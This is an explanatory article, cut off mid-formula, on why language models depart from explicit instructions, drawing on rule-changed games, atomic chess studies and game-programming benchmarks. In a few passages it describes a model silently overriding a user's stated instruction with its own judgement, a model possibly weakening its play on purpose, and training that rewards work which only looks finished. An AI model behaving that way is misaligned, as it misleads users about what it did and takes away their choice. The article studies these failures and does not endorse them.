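# Why language models depart from explicit instructions, and whether more capable models stop doing so

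## What it means to follow an instruction precisely

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models, and people ask them in ordinary language for a summary, a contract or a working program. Instruction following is the ability to produce output that matches such a request. Current models do this well enough that people give them work that would take a specialist days, but the results are often only nearly right. For example, a model may restore the usual form of a rule that the user had changed, or edit a file that the user had told it not to change. Researchers and developers disagree about why this happens and whether better models will stop doing it.

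A constructed example helps to fix the terms. Suppose a user types this request:

> Make noughts and crosses that I can play in a browser against the computer. Change one rule: whoever gets three in a row loses. The computer should play to win. Colour the losing line red. Put nothing on the page except the board and a restart button.

The model returns a program that runs. The board appears, the two sides take turns, and when one of them completes a line, it turns red and the game stops. After a few rounds the user notices that the computer keeps losing. It plays the ordinary strategy for noughts and crosses, completing a line if it can, otherwise blocking the other side's line, and otherwise taking the centre or a corner. Under the changed rule, completing a line loses the game. Blocking is nearly as bad, because it fills a square that the user could not have taken without losing. The model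 applied the new rule to the part of the program that ends the game but not to the part that chooses the moves.

Everything the user stated in this request is an explicit instruction, unlike what the user only wanted or assumed. A constraint is one requirement that someone could check separately, and this request contains six: the game runs in a browser, the opponent is the computer, three in a row loses, the computer plays to win, the losing line turns red, and the page holds only the board and the button. Together, these constraints are the specification. A departure is any difference between the explicit instructions and the model's output, and this request could produce at least five kinds.

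| Departure | What the user finds |
|---|---|
| A constraint dropped | The game stops at three in a row, but the line never turns red. |
| A default restored | The computer still plays for three in a row. |
| Extra work added | A scoreboard and a difficulty menu sit below the board. |
| An open choice filled in wrongly | The computer always moves first, and against correct play the user can never win. |
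| An instruction knowingly replaced | The model's working notes restate the reversed rule and call the ordinary game more fun; the program then awards the win to three in a row. |

A default is what a model does when nothing tells it otherwise. Dropping a constraint and reverting to a default are not always clearly distinct. If a user asks for a colored line and the model leaves it black, it has dropped a constraint but also, in a sense, drawn its usual line. The distinction is still useful because a model can drop any constraint in a long request, but it can revert to a default only where the user asked for something unusual.

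The request leaves open who moves first, and on a three-by-three board this matters a good deal. A first player who takes the centre, and then answers every move with the square directly opposite, never completes a line. A line through the centre needs two opposite squares, which always go to different players, and the second player would already have completed the mirror image of any other line. If the computer always starts and plays this way, the user can do no better than draw. Such a program breaks no explicit instruction, so it is a departure only in a loose sense. It belongs on the list because the line between what a request states and what it merely suggests is rarely clear.

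"Knowingly" here means only that the model mentioned the instruction, either in its written reasoning or in its answer, and then went against it. If the model tells the user about the change in its reply, the user can object. If it replaces the instruction with its own choice and does not mention this in the reply, the departure is a silent override.

The finished program often doesn't show which kind of departure occurred. If the user asked for a game in which three in a row loses, and the computer player tries to get three in a row, the model may have reverted to the usual strategy. It may also have made the opponent weak on purpose so that the user would win, or tried to reverse the strategy but got one sign wrong in the code.

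### Letter, purpose and score

Following the letter of an instruction means doing what its words require, while serving its purpose means achieving what the user wanted from it. The two usually coincide, but they can conflict. Taken literally, the last sentence of the constructed request rules out a short message telling the user who has lost, though many users would welcome one. Conversely, the computer that always starts and always mirrors follows the request to the letter, but the game is miserable to play.

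OpenAI addresses this tension in its Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that when instructions conflict, the model should give priority to both the letter and the spirit of those with higher authority. The October 2026 version of the Spec, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), warns that a purely literal model fails in cases its users did not anticipate, and that a model which "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" substitutes its own judgement for theirs. It recommends that the model raise the consideration and let the user decide. In the example, the model would leave the message out and mention in its reply that it could add one.

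A workable definition is that a model follows an instruction precisely when it keeps to the words where they are clear, uses the instruction's purpose to decide what they leave open, and tells the user when the words and the purpose conflict. This standard is more demanding than literal obedience. It is also harder to test, because checking an output against an instruction's wording is much easier than checking it against the user's intention.

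Tests therefore mostly score compliance with the letter of an instruction, in two ways. Per-constraint accuracy is the share of individual constraints that the outputs meet. Full compliance is the share of outputs that meet every constraint. The faulty game meets five of its six constraints, so it scores 83 per cent on per-constraint accuracy but counts as a failure under full compliance.

Per-constraint accuracy and full compliance can also differ across a batch of programs. If ten programs written to this specification each miss one of the six constraints, per-constraint accuracy is 83 per cent and full compliance is zero. If two programs miss five each and the other eight miss none, per-constraint accuracy is still 83 per cent, but full compliance is 80 per cent. The gap tends to widen as the number of constraints grows. Which figure matters depends on the work, since a summary with one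 wrong heading is still useful but a game with the wrong opponent is hardly what the user asked for.

Both figures are less objective than they look. A grader who treats the reversed rule and the computer's play as a single constraint would count five constraints in the request, four of them met. Quite different behaviours can also fail the same check. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) includes a task in which the model must write without using a certain letter, and it sorts the failures by type. In some, the model attempts the task but uses the letter, and in others it declines the task as infeasible and uses the letter in its explanation. A simple search for the letter marks both as failures, though a user would surely prefer the refusal to a text that breaks the rule without saying so.

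### How a model comes to follow instructions

Nothing in the basic design of a language model makes it obey. That comes from training, which has three broad stages.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across an enormous quantity of text. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, note that this mainly teaches the model to produce plausible continuations, which does not guarantee that it will do what a user asks. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give a clear example from GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The prompt contained a short piece of code and asked what one of its lists was for. GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options, lettered A to D, which would be a likely continuation on an exam paper but did not answer the question.

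Pretraining makes language models tend towards the usual response. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) illustrates this with a request for the capital of France that forbids the word "Paris". Regularities in the training text favour "Paris" before any prohibition is given. Noughts and crosses is probably among the most common programming exercises on the internet, and in nearly all of them the computer tries to get three in a row.

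The next stage is instruction tuning, which trains the model on instructions paired with suitable responses. To make InstructGPT from GPT-3, Ouyang and colleagues hired about forty contractors, who wrote example responses for a training set of some 13,000 prompts. Many of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers. The contractors had to infer what the customer had meant, and to skip a prompt if the task was very unclear.

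Both directions are sensible, and both affect what the model learns. It learns from a stranger's guess about intent, which Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge may differ from what the user had in mind. It presumably also sees few examples of how to handle a very unclear request, such as by asking a question. Formatting habits may come from this stage too. *CAPITU* (2026), a test of instruction following in Brazilian Portuguese, suggests that a learned preference for headers and formatting can override a user's specific request.

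The last stage is reinforcement learning. The model generates responses, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. With InstructGPT the scores came from people at one remove. Contractors ranked between four and nine responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. For each pair in which contractors ranked response *a* above response *b* to prompt *x*, this training reduces the quantity

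−log σ( *r*(*x*, *a*) − *r*(*x*, *b*) )

Here *r* is the reward model's score, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The quantity is small when the reward model scores *a* well above *b*.

The reward *r* is a single number for a whole response, so it does not show which constraint a response broke. If a contractor prefers a polished answer that breaks one constraint to a plain answer that breaks none, the reward model learns that preference. It can learn other preferences the same way. The researchers had told contractors to reward humility about what one can know, and they suspected that this was partly why InstructGPT hedged on simple questions with fairly clear answers.

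The method also limits how far the model can move. During reinforcement the language model trains to maximise

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log( π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*) )

where π is the probability the model now gives to response *y*, π₀ is the probability it gave after instruction tuning, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The second term discourages drift from the earlier model, so that training does not simply exploit quirks in the reward model. In the main version of InstructGPT the researchers mixed in further next-token prediction too, to protect its performance on other language tasks. These are reasonable precautions. They probably also help to preserve old habits along with old skills.

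For mathematics and code, developers can replace human ratings with a program that compares the answer with a known one or runs a set of tests. But such a program rewards only what it checks. The faulty game would pass a test that completes a line and confirms that it turns red. OpenAI lists the general problem among the reasons its models fall short of the Model Spec: a model can produce the right outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave differently in situations that training did not contain.

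### Candidate causes

Five explanations are in play, and each predicts something different about where departures should appear. They do not exclude one another.

The simplest explanation is that a request can contain too many constraints for the model to track. Ouyang and colleagues listed requests with several explicit constraints among InstructGPT's weaknesses, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. If this explanation is right, the model should follow the reversed rule when the user states it alone but miss it when it is one of forty constraints.

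If strong defaults cause these failures, a request's length matters less than how unusual it is. A model that fails at reversed noughts and crosses should manage the ordinary game when the request is equally long, and it might fail at even a short request that asks for something rare enough.

Training may instead have rewarded work that looks finished. If so, models should depart from instructions mostly where a quick look or a standard test would miss it, as in a game that loads, takes turns and ends correctly but departs from the instructions elsewhere. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (2025), a classification of such errors, notes that partial compliance may not surface until someone runs the system, so examining single responses will not reveal it.

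Sometimes an instruction is underspecified, leaving open a choice that matters to the user. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a travel adviser whose developer has specified the tone and ruled out bookings, but has not mentioned visa reminders. Some answers will include them and some will not, and both are valid readings of the developer's text. Adding a sentence should fix this kind of departure, but Yang and colleagues warn that models can follow only so many requirements and that requirements can conflict. It can also be hard to notice that a sentence is missing. A user could request the same program several times and check whether the results differ, but *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) describes how a coding model can settle on the same reading every time, which gives no sign that the description was open.

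Finally, a model may depart from an instruction because of its own judgement about what is best. Developers train models to use judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, asks models to go beyond interpreting specific instructions while remaining faithful to human intent. A model trained this way may infer a goal and pursue it instead of following the instruction's wording. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* describes a similar drift towards an inferred objective and does not regard it as intentional disobedience. Evidence for this cause would be a model correctly restating a short, clear instruction in its own text and then not following it. More capable models could conceivably do this more often, since they are better at finding reasons to depart from an instruction.

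## Playing chess after one rule has been changed

A familiar game with one changed rule isolates the effect of a model's defaults better than most tasks do. The instruction takes a sentence or two, so a model can hardly lose track of it among other constraints, and a chess engine (a program that plays far better than any human) can judge every move. *Reasoning or Reciting?* used this approach in 2023. It swapped the starting squares of the bishops and knights and asked language models whether four-move openings were legal. Half of its 400 openings were legal only on the ordinary board and half only on the altered one, so a model that answered from habit would get every question about the altered board wrong. To check that the models had registered the change, it also asked them to name the squares where the bishops and knights now stood.

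Informal trials are harder to interpret. In *Trustworthy Game Agents*, Tang, Fang and Shah describe a game they played against OpenAI's GPT-4o of UNO, a card game in which players shed their cards by matching colours or numbers. The house rules cut the deck to 56 cards, with a single "Draw Two" card in each colour. The human player used the red one, and some turns later GPT-4o played a second red "Draw Two". When challenged, it agreed at once that no such card existed.

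This looks like a restored default, since the ordinary deck has two of each. But the human dealer hadn't told GPT-4o which seven cards it held, so the model had to invent its hand as it played, and the second red card may just have been a lapse of memory. Tang and colleagues also played noughts and crosses against o3-mini, another OpenAI model, on a five-by-five board where a win required five in a row. The model treated a filled four-square diagonal as a threat, although it could never win. That is closer to a failure to apply a stated rule, but it is one moment in one game.

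### Atomic chess

In atomic chess, every capture sets off an explosion that removes the capturing piece, the captured piece and everything on the eight surrounding squares except pawns. Internet Chess Club's *Atomic*, a short statement of the rules, adds that one explosion does not trigger another, that a player wins by destroying the enemy king, and that no move may destroy the player's own king, so a king can never capture. The board, the pieces, their ordinary moves and the notation are the same as in standard chess. A position written out as a line of text looks identical in both games, so the model can tell which one it is playing only from the stated rule.

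Ryan Co and Karthik Konuganti used atomic chess to test Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, two models from early 2026, and presented the results at workshops of that year's International Conference on Machine Learning. Their paper, *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess*, describes 200 positions from the chess site Lichess, 100 from ordinary games and 100 from atomic games. They kept only positions in which the best ordinary move is a severe blunder under atomic rules, and compared the models' play on the same positions under each set of rules.

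The measure is the loss of winning chances. An engine normally evaluates a position in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. A common way to turn an evaluation *c* into a winning chance is a curve of the form

*W*(*c*) = 100 / (1 + e^(−*kc*))

where *k* sets how steep the curve is. The loss from a move is *W* after the best available move minus *W* after the move the model chose. *Game Arena* (2026), a series of contests between language models, also converts engine evaluations into winning chances. The conversion matters because the same material means different things in different positions. With *k* at 0.004, for illustration, a player who slips from level to three pawns down loses 27 points of winning chances, while one who slips from nine pawns ahead to six loses about 6.

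The average loss across the positions was between 2.1 and 4.6 times as high under atomic rules as under ordinary ones. More reasoning effort reduced the loss under atomic rules, but not to the ordinary level. When Co and Konuganti removed the statement of the rule, performance collapsed.

Without the statement of the rule, a model has no reason to play anything except ordinary chess, which does very badly in these positions. Given the collapse, both models must have made real use of the rule when they had it. They are better described as applying the instruction incompletely than as ignoring it.

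### A move refuted and then played

Co and Konuganti also read the models' written reasoning and found a recurring error that they call unpropagated refutation, in which a model correctly works out that a move is bad under atomic rules and then plays it. They report in *Unpropagated Refutation in Atomic Chess* that this happened even when the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) gave the rule word for word.

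A constructed position illustrates the error. White has moved a knight to f3 and then to g5, Black has moved the queen's pawn to d5, and it is Black's turn. The knight attacks the pawn on f7, which is diagonally next to Black's king on e8.

In ordinary chess this threat is weak. If the knight takes the pawn, the king takes the knight, and White has given up a knight for a pawn. Black can safely reply by moving the king's pawn to e5, which gains space in the centre and exposes the undefended knight to Black's queen.

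Under atomic rules the same reply loses at once. White's knight captures on f7, and the explosion removes the knight and the pawn, along with Black's king on e8, bishop on f8 and knight on g8. Guarding f7 with more pieces would not help, because the game ends before they can recapture. Black can instead push the f-pawn to f6, leaving White nothing to capture on f7. A Lichess forum thread, *Checkmate patterns in AC*, mentions both the threat and this defence.

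A model making the error would write that e5 loses because it allows the capture on f7, which destroys the king. A few lines later, when comparing its options, it would describe e5 as a strong central move that attacks the knight, and submit it. It would have applied the new rule when analysing one line of play but not when choosing between moves. The faulty game of noughts and crosses had much the same defect.

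The model writes down the consequence of the rule and then acts against it. This doesn't seem to be a case of knowingly replacing an instruction with its own judgement, because a model doing that should have some reason for its choice, and this one is trying to win with a move it has just shown to lose. Co and Konuganti, in *Atomic Chess Reveals Compositional Reasoning Failures in LLMs*, describe the fault as a failure to integrate the altered rules into the overall choice of action. They compare it to an agent recognising an action as a violation and carrying it out anyway.

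The same record could have other causes, though. A model may refute a move and then return to it because it finds nothing it likes better, even though a better move existed in each of these positions. The error probably also occurs in ordinary chess. *D-Skill* (2026), which distils one model's knowledge into written guidance for another, includes a warning to a chess-playing agent against committing to a move that its own analysis has already refuted, and the warning doesn't mention altered rules. Atomic chess may just give the error more chances to appear. Counting refuted-then-played moves in the same positions under both sets of rules would show how much the rule change contributes.

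### Hard positions and weak players

Co and Konuganti picked these positions because ordinary chess habits fail in them, so the ratio describes hard cases and does not measure how much worse the models play an average game of atomic chess. They acknowledge this in *Atomic Chess as a Counterfactual Benchmark for Quantifying Rule-Conditioned Generalization*, where they present the filter as a way to move from average to worst-case performance. The effect did not appear in an unfiltered sample.

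On balance, that last result probably strengthens their inference. If the two models were merely weak at atomic chess, or if every mistake were more damaging in that game, one would expect a larger loss in unfiltered positions too. But the filter selects positions where chess habits suggest the wrong move and where a natural-looking move is also disastrous. In the constructed example, almost any quiet move loses as surely as e5 does, so a player with no chess habits who missed the threat would lose just as much. A stricter comparison would use positions that are equally dangerous under atomic rules, but where the losing move would not be a good one in ordinary chess.

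A player can accept a new rule completely and still play badly because they don't know what to aim for. Gu and Yuan, in *EngineLab*, gave game-playing agents different weights on 11 strategic features and ran tournaments in seven chess variants. Six of the 11 features changed sign between games, meaning that something worth pursuing in one game was worth avoiding in another. In most of the variants, the most important feature also differed from that of ordinary chess. Weak moves in atomic chess are therefore, on their own, poor evidence that a model has disregarded the rule. The written refutations are better evidence because in them the model has shown that it can work out the relevant consequence of the rule.

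Another way around the problem is to remove play altogether. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) tested 14 models on finished boards from four games, asking who had won or who had lost. Each board came in two versions, one with the usual rule and one with the rule reversed. In reversed noughts and crosses, for example, three in a row loses. The task needs no strategy and the board is the same in both versions, but average accuracy fell from 67.1 per cent under the usual rules to 52.5 per cent under the reversed ones. For GPT-5.2, the most accurate model tested, it fell from 88.0 to 76.4 per cent.

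Guessing would score about 50 per cent here, so some of the weaker models' results are more informative than the averages. One small model scored 22.7 per cent on reversed Dots and Boxes, a game of claiming squares on a grid. A model that had merely failed to understand the question would not do so badly, so this one must have been answering by the usual rule most of the time.

Alam then replaced "winner" and "loser" in the question with two made-up words, KAP and POM, and the reversed rule stated which player was which. The accuracy gap between the usual and reversed rules fell from 14.6 points to 2.3, but rose to nearly 13 when the prompt added that KAP meant a favourable outcome. The models could evidently read the boards and apply the reversed condition, but the idea of winning made them more likely to give the usual answer. Letting them reason step by step before answering raised accuracy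 under both rules and left a gap of about 11 points.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was an exception. It did slightly better under the reversed rules, but it also scored only 50 per cent on ordinary noughts and crosses, so its results are hard to interpret. Further training on one version of a rule improved a model on that version and made it worse on the opposite one, while training on both improved both. This suggests a habit that developers can weaken, at least for rules they think to include in training.

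Changing how a game looks seems to cause models much less trouble than changing its rules. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguised simple games while keeping their structure, for instance by presenting noughts and crosses without its name and with B and W as the markers. Most models played about as well as before and often identified the hidden game in their reasoning. Atomic chess looks like ordinary chess, but moves have different consequences, so recognising the game misleads the model.

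### Unfamiliar boards under the usual rules

Two other studies keep the rules of chess largely the same and change the positions instead. They offer evidence on whether a model has learned the rules in a form it can apply in any position, which it would presumably need before it could apply an altered rule.

The more encouraging of the two papers is *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, by Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025). They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, on about 528 million chess positions, each labelled with an engine's preferred move. They left certain kinds of position out of the training set, such as boards with three white queens, then tested the model on them. It chose a legal move at least 96 per cent of the time on most of the unfamiliar sets, and still did so 90 per cent of the time on boards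 with as many as 15 knights. They call this ability to follow the rules in unfamiliar positions rule extrapolation.

The model was worse at choosing good moves than legal ones. On the crowded boards it matched the engine's first choice only 2 per cent of the time. It also played Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing everything. About 96 per cent of its moves were legal, but it came last of six in a tournament against weakened engines, winning 107 games out of 500. The study's version for the 2026 machine-learning conference, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, is therefore more cautious, and describes the model's strategic reasoning as more limited than its grasp of the rules.

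This does not contradict the atomic chess study. The transformer reads only board positions, so nobody could tell it that Horde has a different objective. The result shows that such a network can apply the rules of movement to unfamiliar boards when its training concentrates on them, but not whether a general language model can follow a new rule stated in a sentence. In both studies, the models handle local rules fairly well, while their choice of good moves suffers more.

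General language models have trouble even with the local rules. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) asked successive GPT models for the strongest move in 1,500 positions. A third of the positions had each occurred at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third were new but resembled real games, because the researchers had reached them by playing random moves from the starting position. For the last third, they placed the kings and up to ten other pieces per side at random on the board.

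Overall, GPT-3.5 gave an illegal move in 74.7 per cent of positions, GPT-4o in 41.5 per cent and GPT-5, with minimal reasoning, in 33.8 per cent. On the scattered boards, every GPT model at these settings gave illegal moves in at least 70 per cent of positions. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the two models in the atomic study, went from 2.2 per cent on familiar boards to 72 per cent on scattered ones with its extended reasoning switched off. Invalid notation, which counted as illegal and made up 14.4 per cent of its answers, explains some of that rise but is far too rare to explain all of it. Gemini 3 Flash, which gave very few such answers, went from 0.2 to 51.6 per cent.

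Pleiss and colleagues regard the illegal moves as their strongest evidence, with good reason, because a scattered board may well be harder to play but the rules for moving a bishop stay the same. They also measured the average centipawn loss per move, counting any illegal move as a loss of 1,000. The table gives the percentage by which that loss fell at each step.

| Step | Familiar | Near-familiar | Scattered |
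|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o | 70.7 | 35.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 69.9 | 10.8 | 5.7 |
| GPT-5, minimal to moderate reasoning | 77.2 | 85.3 | 64.7 |

Pleiss and colleagues conclude from the first two rows that progress slows where a model has few similar examples to draw on. They suggest, based on the third row, that reasoning mostly amplifies what the model has memorised, because the loss on familiar boards fell even faster. GPT-5's loss per move was about 16 times as high on the scattered boards as on the familiar ones with minimal reasoning, and about 25 times as high with moderate reasoning.

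The measured slowdown is real, but it depends on keeping reasoning to a minimum, which is not how people use these models for difficult work. The two changes of generation together cut the loss on scattered boards by about 14 per cent, while a higher reasoning setting on one model cut it by 65 per cent. The ratio between losses on the two kinds of board can grow even when both losses fall substantially. The remaining loss on scattered boards was still severe, at roughly a bishop or a knight per move, and GPT-5 generated about five times as much text to reach that result as it did on familiar boards.

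### Stronger players since mid-2026

Nobody appears to have published results of the atomic chess test for a model released after mid-2026. These newer models are much better at ordinary chess than earlier ones. *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a hobbyist's table from November 2026, assigns 400 points to a program that plays random moves. It rates GPT-5.4 at 1148 and GPT-6 Astra at 1996, both at high reasoning effort. With that gap, the stronger model should win nearly every game. The table also rates Claude Opus 4.6 at 1174 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 1867, but from only five and eleven games respectively. Older models often failed before their chess skill could be tested. In *LLM CHESS* (2025), several versions of GPT-3.5 lost all 30 of their games because they did not follow the instructions for playing.

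The closest evidence on changed rules comes from *SciGame* (2026), in which models have to discover scientific laws, some of them altered. On one group of altered laws, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 9.7 per cent of attempts when it received four fixed observations and in 16.7 per cent under an adaptive protocol. The success rate of GPT-5.6 Terra, from the previous generation, fell from 8.3 per cent with fixed observations to 1.4 per cent under the adaptive protocol. *SciGame* suggests that familiar laws may keep models from accepting unfamiliar ones. The comparison with chess is loose because a model that has to discover a law can fail without departing from any instruction.

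Improving at ordinary chess could even make a model's atomic ratio look worse. If its average loss falls from 8 points to 2 under the ordinary rules and from 24 to 10 under the atomic ones, it has improved a great deal at both games, but the ratio has risen from 3 to 5. Anyone repeating the study on newer models would do well to report the atomic loss on its own, along with how often the model played a move it had already refuted.

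## Programming a game from written rules

A language model can play a game by choosing each move itself, or it can first turn the written rules into a program. *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) compares the two approaches and favors the program, because a search algorithm can use it to list the legal moves and look far ahead. This avoids the illegal moves that models make when they choose directly, but only if the code has the rules right. The program repeats any mistake in the code in every game, whereas a model that applies the rules afresh at each move may not repeat a mistake it made in an earlier position.

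Errors in code can also stay hidden for a long time. A chess program that handles castling wrongly seems to work until somebody castles. In *GameGen-Verifier*, Jia, Wan and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of finding such errors in 100 generated games. When an AI agent checked the rules by playing the games, it agreed with human judges 58.8 per cent of the time. Their own method, which puts the program into a situation where a given rule applies, makes a few moves and checks the result, agreed with the judges up to 92.2 per cent of the time. Much of the difference presumably comes from rules that the agent never reached while playing.

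### Twelve disguised board games

*Boardwalk* (Becker, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed baseline for board games. The researchers asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o to program 12 games in Python from written rules. Six were obscure and six were well known, including chess, checkers, and noughts and crosses. To keep the models from recalling existing programs, the researchers renamed the games and their pieces. Noughts and crosses became "Peridot", with A and V as markers.

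Each model programmed each game in three ways. In the free-form condition, it received only the rules. In the second, it also received the documentation for Boardwalk, a programming interface that displays the board and runs the turns. It then had to write at least four functions, which decide whether a move is legal, whether the game has finished, who has won and who plays next. In the third, it adapted its own free-form program to the interface. The researchers ran all 108 programs and played at least one ordinary round of each by hand. If an obvious slip stopped a program from running, they recorded and corrected it, then tested the rest of the program.

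The table shows how many of the 12 games each model programmed without any error that the researchers could find, and how many of its 36 programs were unplayable.

| Model | Free-form | With interface | Adapted | Error-free overall | Unplayable overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 9 | 5 | 6 | 20 of 36 (56%) | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 of 36 (28%) | 12 (33%) |
| GPT-4o | 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 of 36 (33%) | 14 (39%) |

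Across the three models, 19 of the 36 free-form programs were free of errors, compared with 10 of the 36 that models wrote for the interface from the start. Only four of the programs written for the interface had mistakes in using it, but errors in the rules of the game increased. The number of programs that misjudged legal moves rose from 7 to 14, and so did the number that ended the game wrongly or named the wrong winner.

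This fits the idea that a model loses track of some requirements when it has more of them to meet. However, the interface also fixes how the rules are divided among functions, which may make some rules harder to write. Each model attempted each game only once per condition, so the exact figures could easily have come out differently.

Some failures had little to do with the games. Several programs never defined the function that decides who plays next, although the documentation listed it as required. Many adapted programs crashed because they still referred to parts of the free-form version that no longer existed.

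In some games, most of the programs got the same rule wrong, whichever model had written them. The checkers programs usually ignored the rule that a player who can capture must do so. In Kharebga, a North African game of capture, the programs removed several trapped pieces at once where the rules did not allow it. In Unashogi, a relative of Japanese chess, they let one piece move diagonally backwards, contrary to its description. For each of these rules, at least one program got it right, so models could evidently implement the rules from the text, though Becker and colleagues accept that their wording may not have been clear enough.

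Ignoring the forced capture rule in checkers could be a default carried over from ordinary play even though the game was disguised, since many casual players ignore the rule too. The rule is also awkward to program, because the code must check whether any other piece could capture something before it can decide whether an ordinary move is legal.

The disguise was probably incomplete anyway, because three in a row on a three-by-three board is easy to recognise under any name. The six well-known games accounted for 38 per cent of all errors, as one would expect if familiarity helped. But the researchers did not measure how hard each game is to program, and none of the programs for Nine Men's Morris, one of those six, was correct. The points on its board lie along connected lines, and the programs often failed to treat two connected points as neighbours when the printed layout left a gap between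 them.

### From a rule to a faulty line of code

In Nine Men's Morris, Kharebga and Unashogi, players first place their pieces on the board and only later try to capture their opponent's. Many of the programs that DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote for these games ended the game after the first move, because the opponent had no pieces yet.

A constructed example shows how this can happen. Suppose the rules include these sentences:

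> Players take turns placing a piece on an empty space. When all pieces have been placed, players take turns moving. A player with no pieces left loses.

A model might write the function that decides whether the game has finished like this:

```python
def game_finished(board):
    return count(board, "A") == 0 or count(board, "V") == 0
```

The function reports that the game is over when either player has no pieces on the board. The program starts normally because Boardwalk checks for an ending only after a move. Player A then places a piece. A now has one piece and V still has none, so the program declares A the winner.

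The function is a fair translation of the last sentence on its own. But the word "left" assumes that the player has already had pieces, and that is true only after the placing phase. A correct version has to combine the two rules:

```python
def game_finished(board, pieces_to_place):
    if pieces_to_place > 0:
        return False
    return count(board, "A") == 0 or count(board, "V") == 0
```

As in atomic chess, the difficulty lies less in any single rule than in carrying it through to the other places where it matters.

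Anyone who starts this program will find the error within seconds. But the Kharebga error appears only when a player traps several pieces between the same two, which may not happen for several games. Becker and colleagues played only one or a few rounds of each program, so some of the 42 programs they found error-free may contain mistakes that never came up.

### A scoring formula that some programs ignored

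Even a program that gets every rule of play right can pursue the wrong goal. AI Productivity's *AI Coding Test* reports a contest called Robot Word Racer, in which four models each wrote a program that searches a grid of letters for words. A word needed at least three letters to be valid. The prompt gave the scoring formula:

points = number of letters − 6

A three-letter word therefore loses three points, a six-letter word scores zero and a seven-letter word earns one point. To get a high score, a program should submit only words of seven letters or more.

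| Model | Total over three rounds |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +854 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 |
| Grok 4.2 Expert | −1,520 |
| GPT-5.3 | −74,383 |

Claude's program set a minimum word length of seven letters. GPT-5.3's program submitted roughly 12,000 short words a round and lost about two points on each. It was good at finding words, and a single check on word length would have prevented the loss.

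In most word games every valid word is worth something, so this looks like a return to the usual rule. The program technically broke no rule, because short words were allowed, but like the faulty noughts and crosses game, it played for the wrong result.

The contest is a vivid illustration but very weak evidence about the models. AI Productivity's account is second-hand, omits the full prompt and the programs, and notes that there were no repeated trials. The three rounds don't count as repeated trials because each model wrote one program and the contest ran it three times. GPT-5.3's program lost between 24,000 and 26,100 points in every round, as one would expect of the same code on similar grids. If a model left out the length condition in one program out of five, a contest like this would still show a heavy loss one time in five.

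The ranking is misleading too. Gemini came second because its program waited for a reply after each word and was so slow that it submitted almost nothing. AI Productivity counts Gemini among the models that ignored the formula, but a score of zero is weak evidence that a model ignored it.

A failure may not be the model's fault, as *Different models solve number-theory race problem*, by yogthos, shows with another programming contest. The prompt allowed programs to do calculations before the clock started. The programs by GPT-5.5 and Grok spent about 100 seconds doing all of their calculations before connecting to the server. The server accepted new players for only ten seconds, a limit that the prompt did not mention, so neither program took part, though both contained correct solutions. The other seven models wisely read the permission more cautiously. A table of results alone would suggest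 that GPT-5.5 and Grok could not do the mathematics.

### Familiar games with changed rules

Boardwalk measures whether models can program a game from its rules, and the word contest hints at what an unusual rule can do, but neither compares the same familiar game with and without a change. *Usando LLMs para Programar Jogos de Tabuleiro e Variações* (Becker, Rossato and Tavares, 2025), by a team from the Boardwalk project, proposes such a comparison. Each model would program six well-known games, requested by name, in three versions: the ordinary game, one with different equipment and one with a different rule. In one version of noughts and crosses, diagonals do not count but filling a two-by-two square wins.

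Naming the game is useful here because it prompts the model to draw on its memory of the game, part of which the sentence about the change then has to override. But the paper describes only the method. The plan was to use the same three models as before so that the results would be comparable, and by late 2026 those models are several generations old.

*Spec2Game* (Cai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on newer models. It contains detailed specifications for 15 kinds of game, such as Snake, Tetris and Space Invaders, and for nine variants of each game, each with one main change from the original. Fourteen models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, programmed the 15 base games three times each. Six of the models also programmed the full set of 150 games.

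Many programs ran well and still got the rules wrong. Of the 630 programs for the base games, 387 started, ran for about five seconds and closed properly, but 87 of those scored below 60 out of 100 for meeting the specification. Across all 630, the average score was 81 for including the right objects, 46 for implementing the rules and 44 for implementing the goals and endings. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99 for running properly and 58 for meeting the specification.

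These scores are not simply the share of rules that a program followed. For each part of the specification, Cai and colleagues calculated

score = 100 × max(0, *r* − *p*/3)

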